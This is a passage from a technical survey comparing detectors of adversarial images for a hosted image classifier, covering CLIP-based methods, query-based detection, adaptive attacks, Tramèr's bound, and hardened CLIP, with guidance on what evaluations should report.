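Two newer detectors use CLIP on other images, but neither compares CLIP's prediction with a classifier's label, so good results for either would not confirm the results for the disagreement score. Krakover and colleagues compare the image with descriptions of noise and tampering. They say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to try using CLIP to detect adversarial images, but they don't cite Han and colleagues, who published a year earlier. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests its detector on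 CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The attacks in those tests target the same CLIP-type model that the detector uses, so there is no separate classifier whose label could be compared with CLIP's prediction.

Besides Tiny-ImageNet, Krakover and colleagues tested photographs of road surfaces from a collection that appeared after CLIP, so CLIP can't have learned from that collection. The same can't be assumed of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so a replication could also include a collection newer than CLIP.

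Repeating the ImageNet tests would take little work because both ResNet50s, the vision transformer and CLIP can be downloaded, and all seven attacks have public code. A new test could include the images that the classifier mislabels and report the detection rate at false alarm rates of 5% and 1%. It could also use the detector to protect a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

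## Other detectors that do without the training data

An operator needs the class names and the label the classifier returned to compare CLIP's prediction with the classifier's. Some operators have neither, while others have more, such as confidence scores, permission to send extra queries or a collection of adversarial examples. Several other detectors use what these operators have and, like the CLIP proposal, don't need the classifier's training images.

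### With only the image and some clean samples

Krakover and colleagues built a detector, A4D, that ignores the classifier. It would work for a vendor that returns only "class 17", and the marketplace could even run it before sending a photograph to the vendor. It uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches descriptions of noise and tampering:

1. Run CLIP's text encoder on ten fixed descriptions, such as "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering".
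2. Compute the cosine similarity between each description and each of 200 clean images, which gives a table of 200 rows and ten columns.
3. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average clean image.
4. Find the first principal component of the table. This is the set of ten weights, with squares that add up to one, whose weighted sum varies most across the clean images.
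5. For a new image, compute the ten similarities, standardise them with the stored means and standard deviations, and take the weighted sum as the score.

Suppose there are only two descriptions, "noise" and "tampering". In this invented example, clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to "noise", with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.22 to "tampering", with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two similarities are positively correlated, both weights are 0.71. An attacked photograph with similarities of 0.23 and 0.25 has standardised values of 3 and 1.5, so its score is 0.71 × 4.5, or 3.2. A clean photograph with similarities of 0.205 and 0.21 has standardised values of 0.5 and −0.5, so its score is 0. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the operator should check that noisier images get higher scores, for instance by adding random noise to a few clean ones.

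The method relies on CLIP's embedding shifting measurably when an image has been attacked. This shift can be large enough to measure but too small to change which class CLIP prefers, so the method is consistent with the finding that attacks on other classifiers rarely fool CLIP.

Krakover and colleagues tested A4D on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, using attacks on four classifiers. The table gives the AUCs. BIM, the basic iterative method, applies FGSM repeatedly. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for attacks that have one.

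| Attack | Wide ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.64% | 94.70% | 99.24% | 93.80% |
| PGD | 99.67% | 98.01% | 98.16% | 95.38% |
| AutoAttack | 99.75% | 96.79% | 98.39% | 97.87% |
| BIM | 99.44% | 96.27% | 97.76% | 83.18% |
| Square | 93.61% | 95.57% | 97.84% | 98.24% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.03% | 86.27% | 77.31% | 62.83% |
| DeepFool | 77.55% | 85.64% | 78.62% | 63.47% |
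| Average | 92.53% | 93.32% | 92.47% | 84.97% |

The detector is much weaker against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool than its averages suggest. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 78% means it catches about 29% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and an AUC of 63% means it catches about 12%. A seller who knows nothing about the detector could get past it just by choosing one of these two attacks.

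Krakover and colleagues attribute the weakness to where the attacks change the image. They ran an edge filter over images and over the changes each attack made, then measured how strongly the two sets of edges correlated. The changes made by Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool followed the outlines in the image more closely than those made by the other attacks, which looked more like the random noise that CLIP is sensitive to.

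This explanation is plausible, but the size of the changes could also matter. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, while the other five attacks have a budget of 8/255, and CLIP's embeddings shift less when the budget is smaller. Scaling all the changes to the same size before scoring the images would help separate the two explanations. With CLIP and the ordinary ResNet50, the disagreement score did almost as well on these two attacks as on the others, because it depends on the wrong label and not on how much noise the attack adds.

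Noise alone explains some of A4D's success. A much simpler detector, which estimates the noise in an image with a wavelet transform, matches A4D's AUC on FGSM attacks against the Wide ResNet and exceeds it on those against ResNet34 (99.58% to 94.70%). But it is no better than chance on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, so CLIP's embeddings must contain some sign of an attack besides noise.

### How much A4D depends on its descriptions

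A4D needs no adversarial examples to run, but Krakover and colleagues used some to design it, choosing its ten descriptions by hand according to how well they worked on a validation set. The wording matters a great deal. "An image with noise" is one of the ten, while "A noisy image" failed to separate clean images from any of the attacks. An operator can reuse the published descriptions, but they may not work with a different encoder, and testing them would require adversarial examples.

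The DeiT-Small results are also not an independent test. All seven AUCs are identical to the validation results that Krakover and colleagues used to choose the principal component over simpler ways of combining the similarities. That choice probably made little difference, since the best alternative averaged 91.53%. The choice of descriptions may have mattered more and could have raised the results for the other three classifiers too, because the tests used the same data set and attacks.

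On the marketplace, A4D would raise different false alarms than the disagreement score. It doesn't react to clean photographs that the classifier mislabels, which cause many of the disagreement score's false alarms. But it might flag grainy photographs taken in poor light, or photographs that a seller has compressed several times. It would also flag attacks that failed to change the label. Krakover and colleagues say that the clean images must represent those the detector will screen, and they list changes in the type of image as an unsolved problem.

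An operator who has the label and class names could get both scores from the same CLIP embedding with almost no extra computation. Setting each threshold at a false alarm rate of 2.5% would keep the combined rate at or below 5%. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but it could help because the two scores respond to different signs of an attack.

### With adversarial examples to train on

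An operator who has adversarial examples can train a detector instead of searching for good descriptions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a CLIP-based detector for photographs of faces. Their paper appeared in April 2025, more than a year before A4D, so Krakover and colleagues were not the first to use CLIP for this task. They may be the first to do so without training on adversarial examples or using the classifier's output.

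The face detector leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and adds two small trainable parts:

- The adapter is a two-layer network that adjusts the image embedding. If f is the embedding and A(f) is the adapter's output, the detector uses αA(f) + (1 − α)f, where α sets the strength of the adjustment.
- Prompt tuning replaces the wording of the descriptions with 4 to 24 trainable vectors, followed by the word "Clean" or "Adversarial". Training adjusts the vectors until attacked images match the "Adversarial" description better.

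The full detector combines the two parts, partly by averaging their confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 from each of eight attacks. On a test set of 106,344 images, its accuracy was between 99.80% and 99.87%, depending on the attack. The adapter alone reached at least 99.77%, so combining the parts improved accuracy very little.

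In a harder test, a detector trained only on FGSM had to recognise seven other attacks. Its accuracy stayed above 98% on six of them but fell to 94.47% on TIPIM. Its macro-F1 score, which gives clean and adversarial images equal weight, was only 84.39% on TIPIM. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 suggests that one kind of image was much more common in the test set, which inflates accuracy.

All eight attacks use gradients, and most are variants of FGSM or PGD. The tests did not include Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool or Square, so they don't show whether training would fix A4D's main weakness. They also used only images of faces, which are much more alike than a marketplace's photographs.

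Even a few adversarial examples can be useful. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) describes SimCat, a detector that puts a linear classifier on top of a frozen image encoder. The encoder, SimCLR, learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. It turns an image into 2,048 numbers, so the detector has only 2,049 values to learn, one weight for each number plus a constant.

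In tests using only PGD attacks on photographs of house numbers, SimCat correctly classified 77.3% of images as clean or adversarial after training on two pairs of clean and attacked images, and over 85% after five pairs. On ImageNet, with eight kinds of attack and five examples of each, its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same linear classifier was about 6 points less accurate when it used features from an ordinary ResNet50. An accuracy of 68.5% is too low for screening uploads, but the experiment showed that a general-purpose encoder can pick up traces of an attack without further training.

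Without the vendor's weights, the marketplace would have to make its training examples by attacking a public classifier. In images made by Krakover and colleagues, the same attack leaves different patterns when aimed at different classifiers, so a detector trained this way may do worse against attacks on the vendor's model.

### With query access to a hosted model

Shen and colleagues designed their detector, Falcon, for the many commercial services that return confidence scores along with labels. Its operator sends each image to the service twice, once unchanged and once with added noise, and doesn't need the service's training images or a complete list of its labels.

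Attacks that look for small changes usually leave an image close to the decision boundary, so a little noise can change its label again. A clean image is usually further from the boundary. In one example, a clean photograph of a football kept its label until the noise reached an intensity of about 2.4, while the attacked version changed label at 0.1. Noise at an intensity between these two values would therefore change the attacked image's label but not the clean one's.

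Random noise works poorly because it also damages the parts of the image that the classifier needs. Falcon therefore generates noise to suit each image:

1. One network compresses the image and reconstructs it. The difference between the original and the reconstruction, n, consists mostly of fine detail, including part of any adversarial change.
2. A second network looks at n and chooses an intensity σ. Training minimises 1/σ + 0.1‖σn‖, where the first term favours strong noise and the second penalises changing the image too much.
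3. The detector sends both x and x + σn to the service and compares the answers.

The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of confidence scores, plus 1 if the label changes. If the label stays the same and the similarity is 0.98, the score is 0.02. If the label changes and the similarity is 0.40, the score is 1.60. Both networks learn only from clean images.

Shen and colleagues measured the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the range of these rates across ten attacks for the ResNet50s and four for the commercial services.

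| Service or classifier | Images used to train Falcon | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | Other images from CIFAR-10 | 85% to 94% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Other images from ImageNet | 89% to 94% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Images from ten of its 1,000 classes | 80% to 85% |
| Six commercial services | ImageNet | 78% to 96% |

The six services belonged to Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. The detection rate averaged 87% over all 24 combinations of service and attack, somewhat better than the "about 80%" in the abstract. But each result comes from only 100 photographs, so a single detection rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 5% means five photographs. On the same services, feature squeezing caught between 6% and 48% of attacks. A method that adds random noise caught 59% to 76%, but it had false alarm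 rates of 11% to 15% and needed around 1,000 queries per image.

The clean images used for training have to resemble those the detector will screen. When Shen and colleagues trained Falcon on ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-10, it caught 84% of AutoAttack examples. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ImageNet, it caught 59%. Detectors trained on either CIFAR-10 or ten ImageNet classes caught less than 10% of attacks on photographs of faces. The marketplace has plenty of suitable images in its past uploads, but a new service might not.

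Falcon might work even for the marketplace, whose vendor returns only a label. Shen and colleagues leave this case for future work, but one of their experiments suggests it's feasible. When they ignored the confidence scores and checked only whether the label changed, Falcon caught 88.70% of AutoAttack examples instead of 93.82%, with a false alarm rate of 5.28%. The operator couldn't adjust this rate with a threshold, because a label either changes or doesn't. The marketplace would also pay for two queries per photograph instead of one.

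### Whether prediction inconsistency needs the training set

Shen and colleagues claim that detectors based on an auxiliary model or on inconsistent predictions need the protected classifier's training set. Their claim describes auxiliary models that the operator has to train, so it doesn't rule out using CLIP, which is already trained. MIAED, one of the detectors they tested, trains a small network and raises an alarm whenever the network and the classifier assign different labels. On ImageNet, it caught only 66% to 73% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 10.6%. Shen and colleagues say that the classifier is harder for an auxiliary model to match when there are more labels.

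They didn't test CLIP as an auxiliary model, and CLIP doesn't need the operator to train anything. Feature squeezing is another exception, which they acknowledge elsewhere in the same work by listing it among the methods that use only labels and confidence scores.

They do identify a real limit, which is that CLIP can serve as an auxiliary model only if the operator knows every label the service can return. In their more difficult tests, the operator knows only some of the labels, which is realistic for large commercial services. Falcon doesn't need the full list because it compares the service's answers only with each other.

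### With the model's outputs and substitute data

Another group of methods trains on substitute data, either unrelated images or artificial ones. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DAD*, describe a detector for operators who have the trained classifier but not its training images. It works in four stages:

1. Train a second classifier on any labelled data set.
2. Make adversarial examples that fool this second classifier.
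3. Train a small network to tell clean from adversarial images by looking at the second classifier's logits, which are its raw class scores before softmax.
4. Attach the small network to the classifier that needs protection, and adapt it using unlabelled images from the place of use, some clean and some adversarial.

The last stage uses source-free domain adaptation. The network groups the new images into two clusters, which serve as provisional labels. Training also makes its prediction for each image more confident while keeping the average prediction close to half clean and half adversarial.

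Nayak and colleagues report that the detector caught 91.42% of adversarial examples against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The method then removes fine detail from flagged images and classifies them again. This raised the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.02%. The detector may still have flagged many clean images by mistake, because the classifier can label a clean image correctly even after it loses some detail.

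The adaptation stage would be a problem for the marketplace because it keeps the predictions half clean and half adversarial. That makes sense for a test set that contains both versions of each image, but if only one upload in 1,000 is adversarial, it pushes the network to label clean images as adversarial. The method also needs logits, which a hosted service may not return.

*DAD++* (2023) applies a later version of DAD to classifiers that someone has adapted to a new kind of image without access to the original training images.

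Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, defend models that the operator can only query. They generate artificial images, collect the model's outputs and train a copy of the model on both (model stealing). They use the copy to build a filter that removes noise from each image and restores lost detail before the image reaches the real model. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 32 to 39 percentage points over their baseline.

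The filter cleans images without flagging them, so the marketplace would have no false alarms to review, but it also wouldn't learn which sellers had attacked it. The bigger obstacle is that a customer who copies the model to protect it may be breaking the terms of service. Shen and colleagues point out that vendors restrict access partly to prevent copying.

### When CLIP is the model under attack

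Some detectors use CLIP because CLIP is the model they protect. Their results are often excellent, but they don't measure how well the detectors would catch attacks on the vendor's classifier. These detectors examine CLIP's embedding, which attacks on CLIP are designed to change but attacks on the vendor's classifier may hardly affect.

GeoDetect measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of clean images. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings from CLIP and similar models spread out mainly along a few directions. They argue that attacks push an embedding away from the region that clean images occupy, which increases its average distance to a random clean image. To prove this, they assume that clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some surface and adversarial ones more than 3α away from it. This assumption alone doesn't guarantee a larger average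 distance, because two clean embeddings can be far apart along the surface, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

The simplest version averages the distance from the new image to its ten nearest neighbours in a random batch of clean images. For the ResNet50 version of CLIP, with an attack budget of 8/255, the AUC was 100% on CIFAR-10 and three other data sets and 99.65% or more on ImageNet. The method did much worse on ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in a further network. When the attack targeted the merged representation, the AUC on ImageNet was 51.92%.

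An operator could compute the same distances to protect another classifier, since this requires only clean images, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues didn't test it. In a related experiment, before choosing written descriptions, Krakover and colleagues scored images by how close their CLIP embeddings were to the point where they expected attacks to move them. The AUC ranged from 66% on Carlini-Wagner to 94% on FGSM. The measure is different, but the results suggest that distances in CLIP's embedding space are much less reliable when the attack targets another model.

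The detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far also protects CLIP-type models. It compares an image with many general descriptions, arranged in seven categories, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, which the researchers call a response profile. Four numbers per category describe how strongly and evenly the image matches its descriptions. The other 15 include measures of how far the response differs from that of clean images, whether related descriptions get similar responses, and how much the response changes after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. A small network learns to tell clean profiles from adversarial ones.

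When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained and tested the detector on the same attack, the AUC was between 91.04% and 99.95% across three data sets and three encoders. When they trained it only on PGD, the AUC on four other attacks was between 90.13% and 99.81%. One of these attacks, Flow, bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

CLIP's confidence in its top label sometimes worked as well as the response profile. For one encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, it beat the response profile on four of five attacks. But on STL-10, its detection performance fell as low as 58%, while the response profile never dropped below 95%.

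These tests also provide a rare check on converting an AUC into a detection rate. The full detector had an AUC of 98.70% on CIFAR-10 under PGD and caught 92.85% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, close to the 93.4% that the bell-curve formula predicts. For a reduced version with an AUC of 94.69%, the formula predicts 73.9%, and the measured rate was 74.10%. The formula works for this detector, but it may still be wrong for disagreement scores, which have a different distribution.

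*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) edits CLIP's weights so that an attack triggers a strong internal signal, then corrects the images it flags. The method requires full access to the protected model and 1,000 adversarial examples, so a customer of a hosted service can't use it.

These detectors would suit the marketplace if its vendor had built the classifier on a version of CLIP and the marketplace knew which one. They might also help protect CLIP when it is the auxiliary model, because an attack that fools both models also has to change CLIP's embedding of the image.

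### Matching the detector to the available information

Scores from different test sets can't show which detector is best. For example, two research groups tested feature squeezing on ImageNet with a ResNet50 as the protected classifier, and their results conflict. Han and colleagues measured an AUC of 32% against AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Shen and colleagues found that it caught 55% of AutoAttack examples at a false alarm rate of 5%, which implies an AUC of at least 53%. Different attack settings could explain the conflict, since Han and colleagues measured an AUC of 90% with a budget of 1/255.

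The measures differ too, and accuracy depends on the mix of clean and adversarial images. The results in the last column come from each detector's own tests, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the detectors.

| What the operator has | Suitable detector | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The image and about 200 clean images | A4D, by Krakover and colleagues | Average AUC of 85% to 93% on Tiny-ImageNet |
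| Clean images, all class names and the predicted label | Disagreement with CLIP, by Han and colleagues | Average AUC of 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Clean images and thousands of adversarial examples | CLIP with an adapter and tuned prompts, by Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy of 99.8% or more on faces, for attacks seen in training |
| A few adversarial examples of each attack | SimCat, by Moayeri and Feizi | Accuracy of 68.5% on ImageNet |
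| Clean images, labels with confidence scores and a second query | Falcon, by Shen and colleagues | Detection rate of 78% to 96% at 5% false alarms on commercial services |
| The classifier's logits, unrelated labelled images and a mix of clean and attacked images | DAD, by Nayak and colleagues | Detection rate of 91% on CIFAR-10 |
| Clean images, where CLIP is the protected model | GeoDetect, by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | AUC of 99.65% or more for CLIP with a ResNet50, using nearest neighbours |
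| Clean and adversarial images, where CLIP is the protected model | Response profiles, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | AUC of 91% to nearly 100% for attacks seen in training |

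## Testing against an attacker who knows about the second model

In the tests of CLIP's disagreement score, every attack targeted only the protected classifier. A seller who knows about CLIP would instead want an altered photograph of a knife that both models label "spoon". The disagreement score would then be low, so the detector would let the photograph through.

### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

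A budget of 8/255 permits an enormous number of altered versions of each image. An ordinary attack finds one that fools the classifier, and any effect on CLIP is incidental. The benchmarks measure only how often that effect is large enough to hide the attack. An adaptive attack searches for a version that fools both models, and one may well exist, because CLIP is easy to fool when attacked directly.

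The attacker can succeed without making the wrong label CLIP's top choice. With an alarm threshold of 0.95, a photograph passes if CLIP gives "spoon", the wrong label, a probability of 5%. Poor agreement on clean images forces the threshold up, so it also helps an adaptive attacker.

### Adaptive results for the disagreement score

Han and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker had full knowledge of both models and a budget of 8/255. The table compares this attack with PGD attacks of the same budget on the classifier alone. The detection rates are estimates from the AUCs, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

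| Protected classifier | AUC, PGD on the classifier alone | AUC, adaptive attack | Detected at 5% false alarms, PGD | Detected at 5% false alarms, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.54% | 58.13% | 92% | 9% |
| VGG19 on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 99.68% | 87.19% | 99% | 48% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, ordinary | 98.54% | 79.28% | 92% | 31% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, adversarially trained | 96.17% | 86.00% | 80% | 45% |

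With the ordinary VGG19, the detector is only a little better than guessing. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to convolutional networks and vision transformers both being vulnerable, which lets one attack mislead both models.

These figures are for the vision transformer, and Han and colleagues report no adaptive result for CLIP. There is little reason to expect CLIP to do better, because it is no more robust than the transformer when attacked directly and agrees less often with the classifier on clean images. This is an inference, though, and CLIP's different training could make it harder to fool both CLIP and the classifier with one change to the image.

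The adaptive AUCs are also upper limits on the detector's performance against the best possible attack. Han and colleagues used one search method and weighted both models equally, and a stronger search could lower the AUCs further. If an attack makes the auxiliary model more confident in the wrong label than it usually is in the right one, adversarial examples score lower than clean images and the AUC drops below 50%, the level of chance.

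The results for the adversarially trained classifiers look better, but Han and colleagues don't report how often the adaptive attack succeeded. Suppose the attack makes the transformer choose "spoon" while the classifier still correctly returns "knife". The detector raises an alarm because the models disagree, although the attack has failed. If Han and colleagues counted such images as detected adversarial examples, failed attacks raised the AUC. If they excluded these images, the AUC may depend on few images. Ordinary PGD with the same budget failed more than half the time against the adversarially trained VGG19, and fooling a second model as well should be harder.

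### How realistic full knowledge is

Han and colleagues reply that the adaptive attack is "an idealized scenario", because the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the detector, while the detector has access only to the classifier's output. They add that many other detectors have failed under the same condition. The first point is partly valid for the marketplace, because its sellers usually can't download the vendor's model and many won't know that a second model exists.

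An attacker can obtain CLIP more easily than an auxiliary model that the operator trained in private. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the vision transformer themselves, so an attacker would have to steal or imitate it. Anyone can download CLIP, and Han and colleagues link to the weights they used. The operator can keep the encoder version, the descriptions and the threshold secret, but an attacker may guess the first two because the number of popular encoders is limited and most users start from the same default sentence. Attacks prepared on public CLIP models can also transfer to other classifiers, so keeping the vendor's weights secret does not fully protect the classifier.

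The most realistic informed attacker has CLIP but not the vendor's weights. Han and colleagues tested attackers who ignore the auxiliary model and one who knows both models completely, but none in between. The detector would probably do better against an attacker who has only CLIP than against one who knows both models, and worse than against those who ignore the auxiliary model. Its likely AUC is therefore anywhere between 58% and 98%.

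### Detector-aware attacks on response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a CLIP-based detector against attacks designed with the detector in mind. Their detector looks for unusual patterns in how an image matches general descriptions. The table gives its AUCs with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, standard | STL-10, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
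| PGD | 98.87% | 82.4% | 98.02% | 86.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.59% | 78.6% | 98.23% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.91% | 76.9% | 99.48% | 84.1% |
| Mean | 99.5% | 79.3% | 98.6% | 83.8% |

In the standard test, the attacks tried only to change CLIP's classification. In the detector-aware test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far made separate adversarial examples for each detector, using attacks that also took that detector into account. They don't give the settings for this part of the attack, so it's hard to judge how strong it was. They also gave all the detectors the same number of images. That number may differ from the one in the standard test, so the attack may not explain the whole drop.

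They conclude that the detector "retains substantial discrimination". That is fair in comparison with four detectors based on distances or densities in CLIP's embedding space, which had mean AUCs of only 65% to 75%. One of those detectors uses the distance to the nearest clean images, the approach that reached 100% on CIFAR-10 in GeoDetect's ordinary tests. For screening uploads, though, a mean AUC of 79.3% corresponds to catching about 31% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 83.8% to about 40%.

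These results can't replace a detector-aware test of the disagreement score, because an attacker can keep that score low only by fooling two different models. Krakover and colleagues report no such test of A4D, though an attacker could reconstruct nearly all of it from its ten published descriptions and the public CLIP model.

### Why strong claims about detection need strong evidence

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to every change within a budget ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every change within ε/2. The difference in difficulty between detection and classification is therefore smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

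A detector is robust on an image, in this sense, if two things hold. The system labels the clean image correctly without an alarm, and for every altered version within ε it either returns the correct label or raises an alarm. The new classifier then works as follows:

1. Run the system on the image. If there is no alarm, return its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of this one for one that raises no alarm, and return the label of that image.

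In this example, the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, meaning that any image within that distance of the original either raises an alarm or gets the correct label. Somebody alters a photograph of a knife by at most 4 levels, and the detector raises an alarm. A search of all images within 4 levels of the altered one will find an image that raises no alarm, because the original photograph is in that range. Any such image is at most 8 levels from the original, so its label must be "knife". Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, because a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

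The search makes this classifier too slow to use in practice, since even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which could have up to nine settings. Tramèr argues that the classifier would still be a breakthrough, because nobody knows how to gain robustness by spending more computation on each image. Evidence suggests that robust classifiers don't have enough training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into a similarly slow detector robust within ε.

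Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Three of the detectors described earlier are among these 12:

| Detector | Images | Implied accuracy under attack, at half the budget | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
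| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |

Such claims could be true despite the proof, but only if the researchers had made a breakthrough without noticing. Tramèr thinks it more likely that their attacks were too weak, because most of the tests used fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

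The same check can be applied to the disagreement score, but it has to use the estimated detection rates, because Tramèr warns that an AUC alone gives no useful bound. His method adds up the false alarms, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary mistakes. For the ordinary VGG19 with the vision transformer, under PGD with a budget of 8/255, these are about 5%, 8% and 8%. If that result held for every possible attack, it would imply a classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255. That would match the accuracy of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, which needed adversarial training, though neither VGG19 nor the transformer had any. Under the adaptive attack, the missed attacks rise to about 91%, so the three errors add up to more than 100% and no longer imply any guaranteed accuracy.

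Detectors can still be useful against weaker attackers. The proof applies to detectors that withstand every change within the budget, and a seller who runs a downloaded attack on a public classifier tries only a tiny part of those changes. A detector can catch most such sellers without implying anything about robust classification, but anyone who claims that it works has to specify which attackers it works against.

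### Using a hardened version of CLIP

The adaptive attack did much less damage when the protected classifier was adversarially trained. The marketplace can't retrain the vendor's classifier, but it can choose a more robust version of CLIP as the second model. This should also make the attack harder, since the attacker has to fool both models.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes FARE, a method that trains a copy of CLIP's image encoder so that the embedding of an attacked image stays close to the embedding the original CLIP gives the clean image. If φ is the new encoder and φ₀ the original, training reduces the largest value of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all altered versions z of image x within the attack budget. FARE needs no labels or descriptions, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The resulting models have been released. An earlier method,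 TeCoA, trains on ImageNet's labels and class descriptions, which reduces accuracy on other tasks more than FARE does.

Schlarmann and colleagues hardened ViT-L/14, the encoder that Han and colleagues used. The table shows how LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, scored using embeddings from each version of the encoder. Each score is an average over two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks, so it is not a classification accuracy.

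| Version of CLIP | Clean images | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

The gain is large, but the hardened versions still lose more than half their score at 4/255, and the adaptive test of the disagreement score allowed perturbations twice that size. A hardened CLIP would therefore probably make adaptive attacks succeed less often without preventing them.

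Hardening CLIP consistently lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) both report this loss for zero-shot classification. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a hardened ViT-B/32 averages 55.84% accuracy on clean images and 38.39% under attacks with a budget of just 1/255. On a task where it had that clean accuracy, it could agree with a 90% accurate classifier on at most 66% of clean images. The detector would then miss more ordinary attacks.

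FARE limits this problem by keeping the embeddings close to the original ones. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small shifts in an embedding cause only small shifts in its similarities, but CLIP's scaling factor magnifies the shifts in similarity, so the operator still has to recalibrate after switching.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested a hardened CLIP as the auxiliary model. Han and colleagues did try adversarially trained convolutional networks in that role, and one beat CLIP on ImageNet under ordinary attacks, so hardening doesn't necessarily make a model unsuitable. They did not report results for those networks against adaptive attacks. The closest experiment with FARE is in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which uses it to harden a detector of AI-generated images. The hardened detector did much better on attacked images and only slightly worse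 on clean ones, but its task was to tell real images from generated ones, with no second model to compare.

### What an evaluation should report

An operator can judge a claim about a CLIP-based detector only if the evaluation gives the following:

- What the attacker knows about the classifier, the auxiliary model, the descriptions and the threshold. There should be separate results for an attacker who ignores CLIP, one who has CLIP but not the classifier's weights, and one who has everything.
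- The perturbation budgets, and evidence that the adaptive attack was a serious attempt, for instance that a longer search no longer lowers the detection rate.
- The share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and avoid an alarm, with a statement of how failed attacks were counted.
- Detection rates at false alarm rates of 5% and 1%, as well as the AUC, with thresholds set on separate clean images before the attacks.
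- The false alarm rate on all clean images, including those the classifier mislabels, and how often the two models agree on them.
- Tramèr's combined error, which is the share of images that the system mislabels or flags when clean, or for which some altered version gets through with a wrong label. Researchers can then compare the result with the best robust classifiers at half the budget.
- The exact version of CLIP, the class descriptions and the image preparation, so that others can repeat the attack as well as the defence.
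- The number of images behind each figure and its margin of error, especially where few attacks succeeded.
- Results for a hardened CLIP next to the original, on both clean and attacked images.
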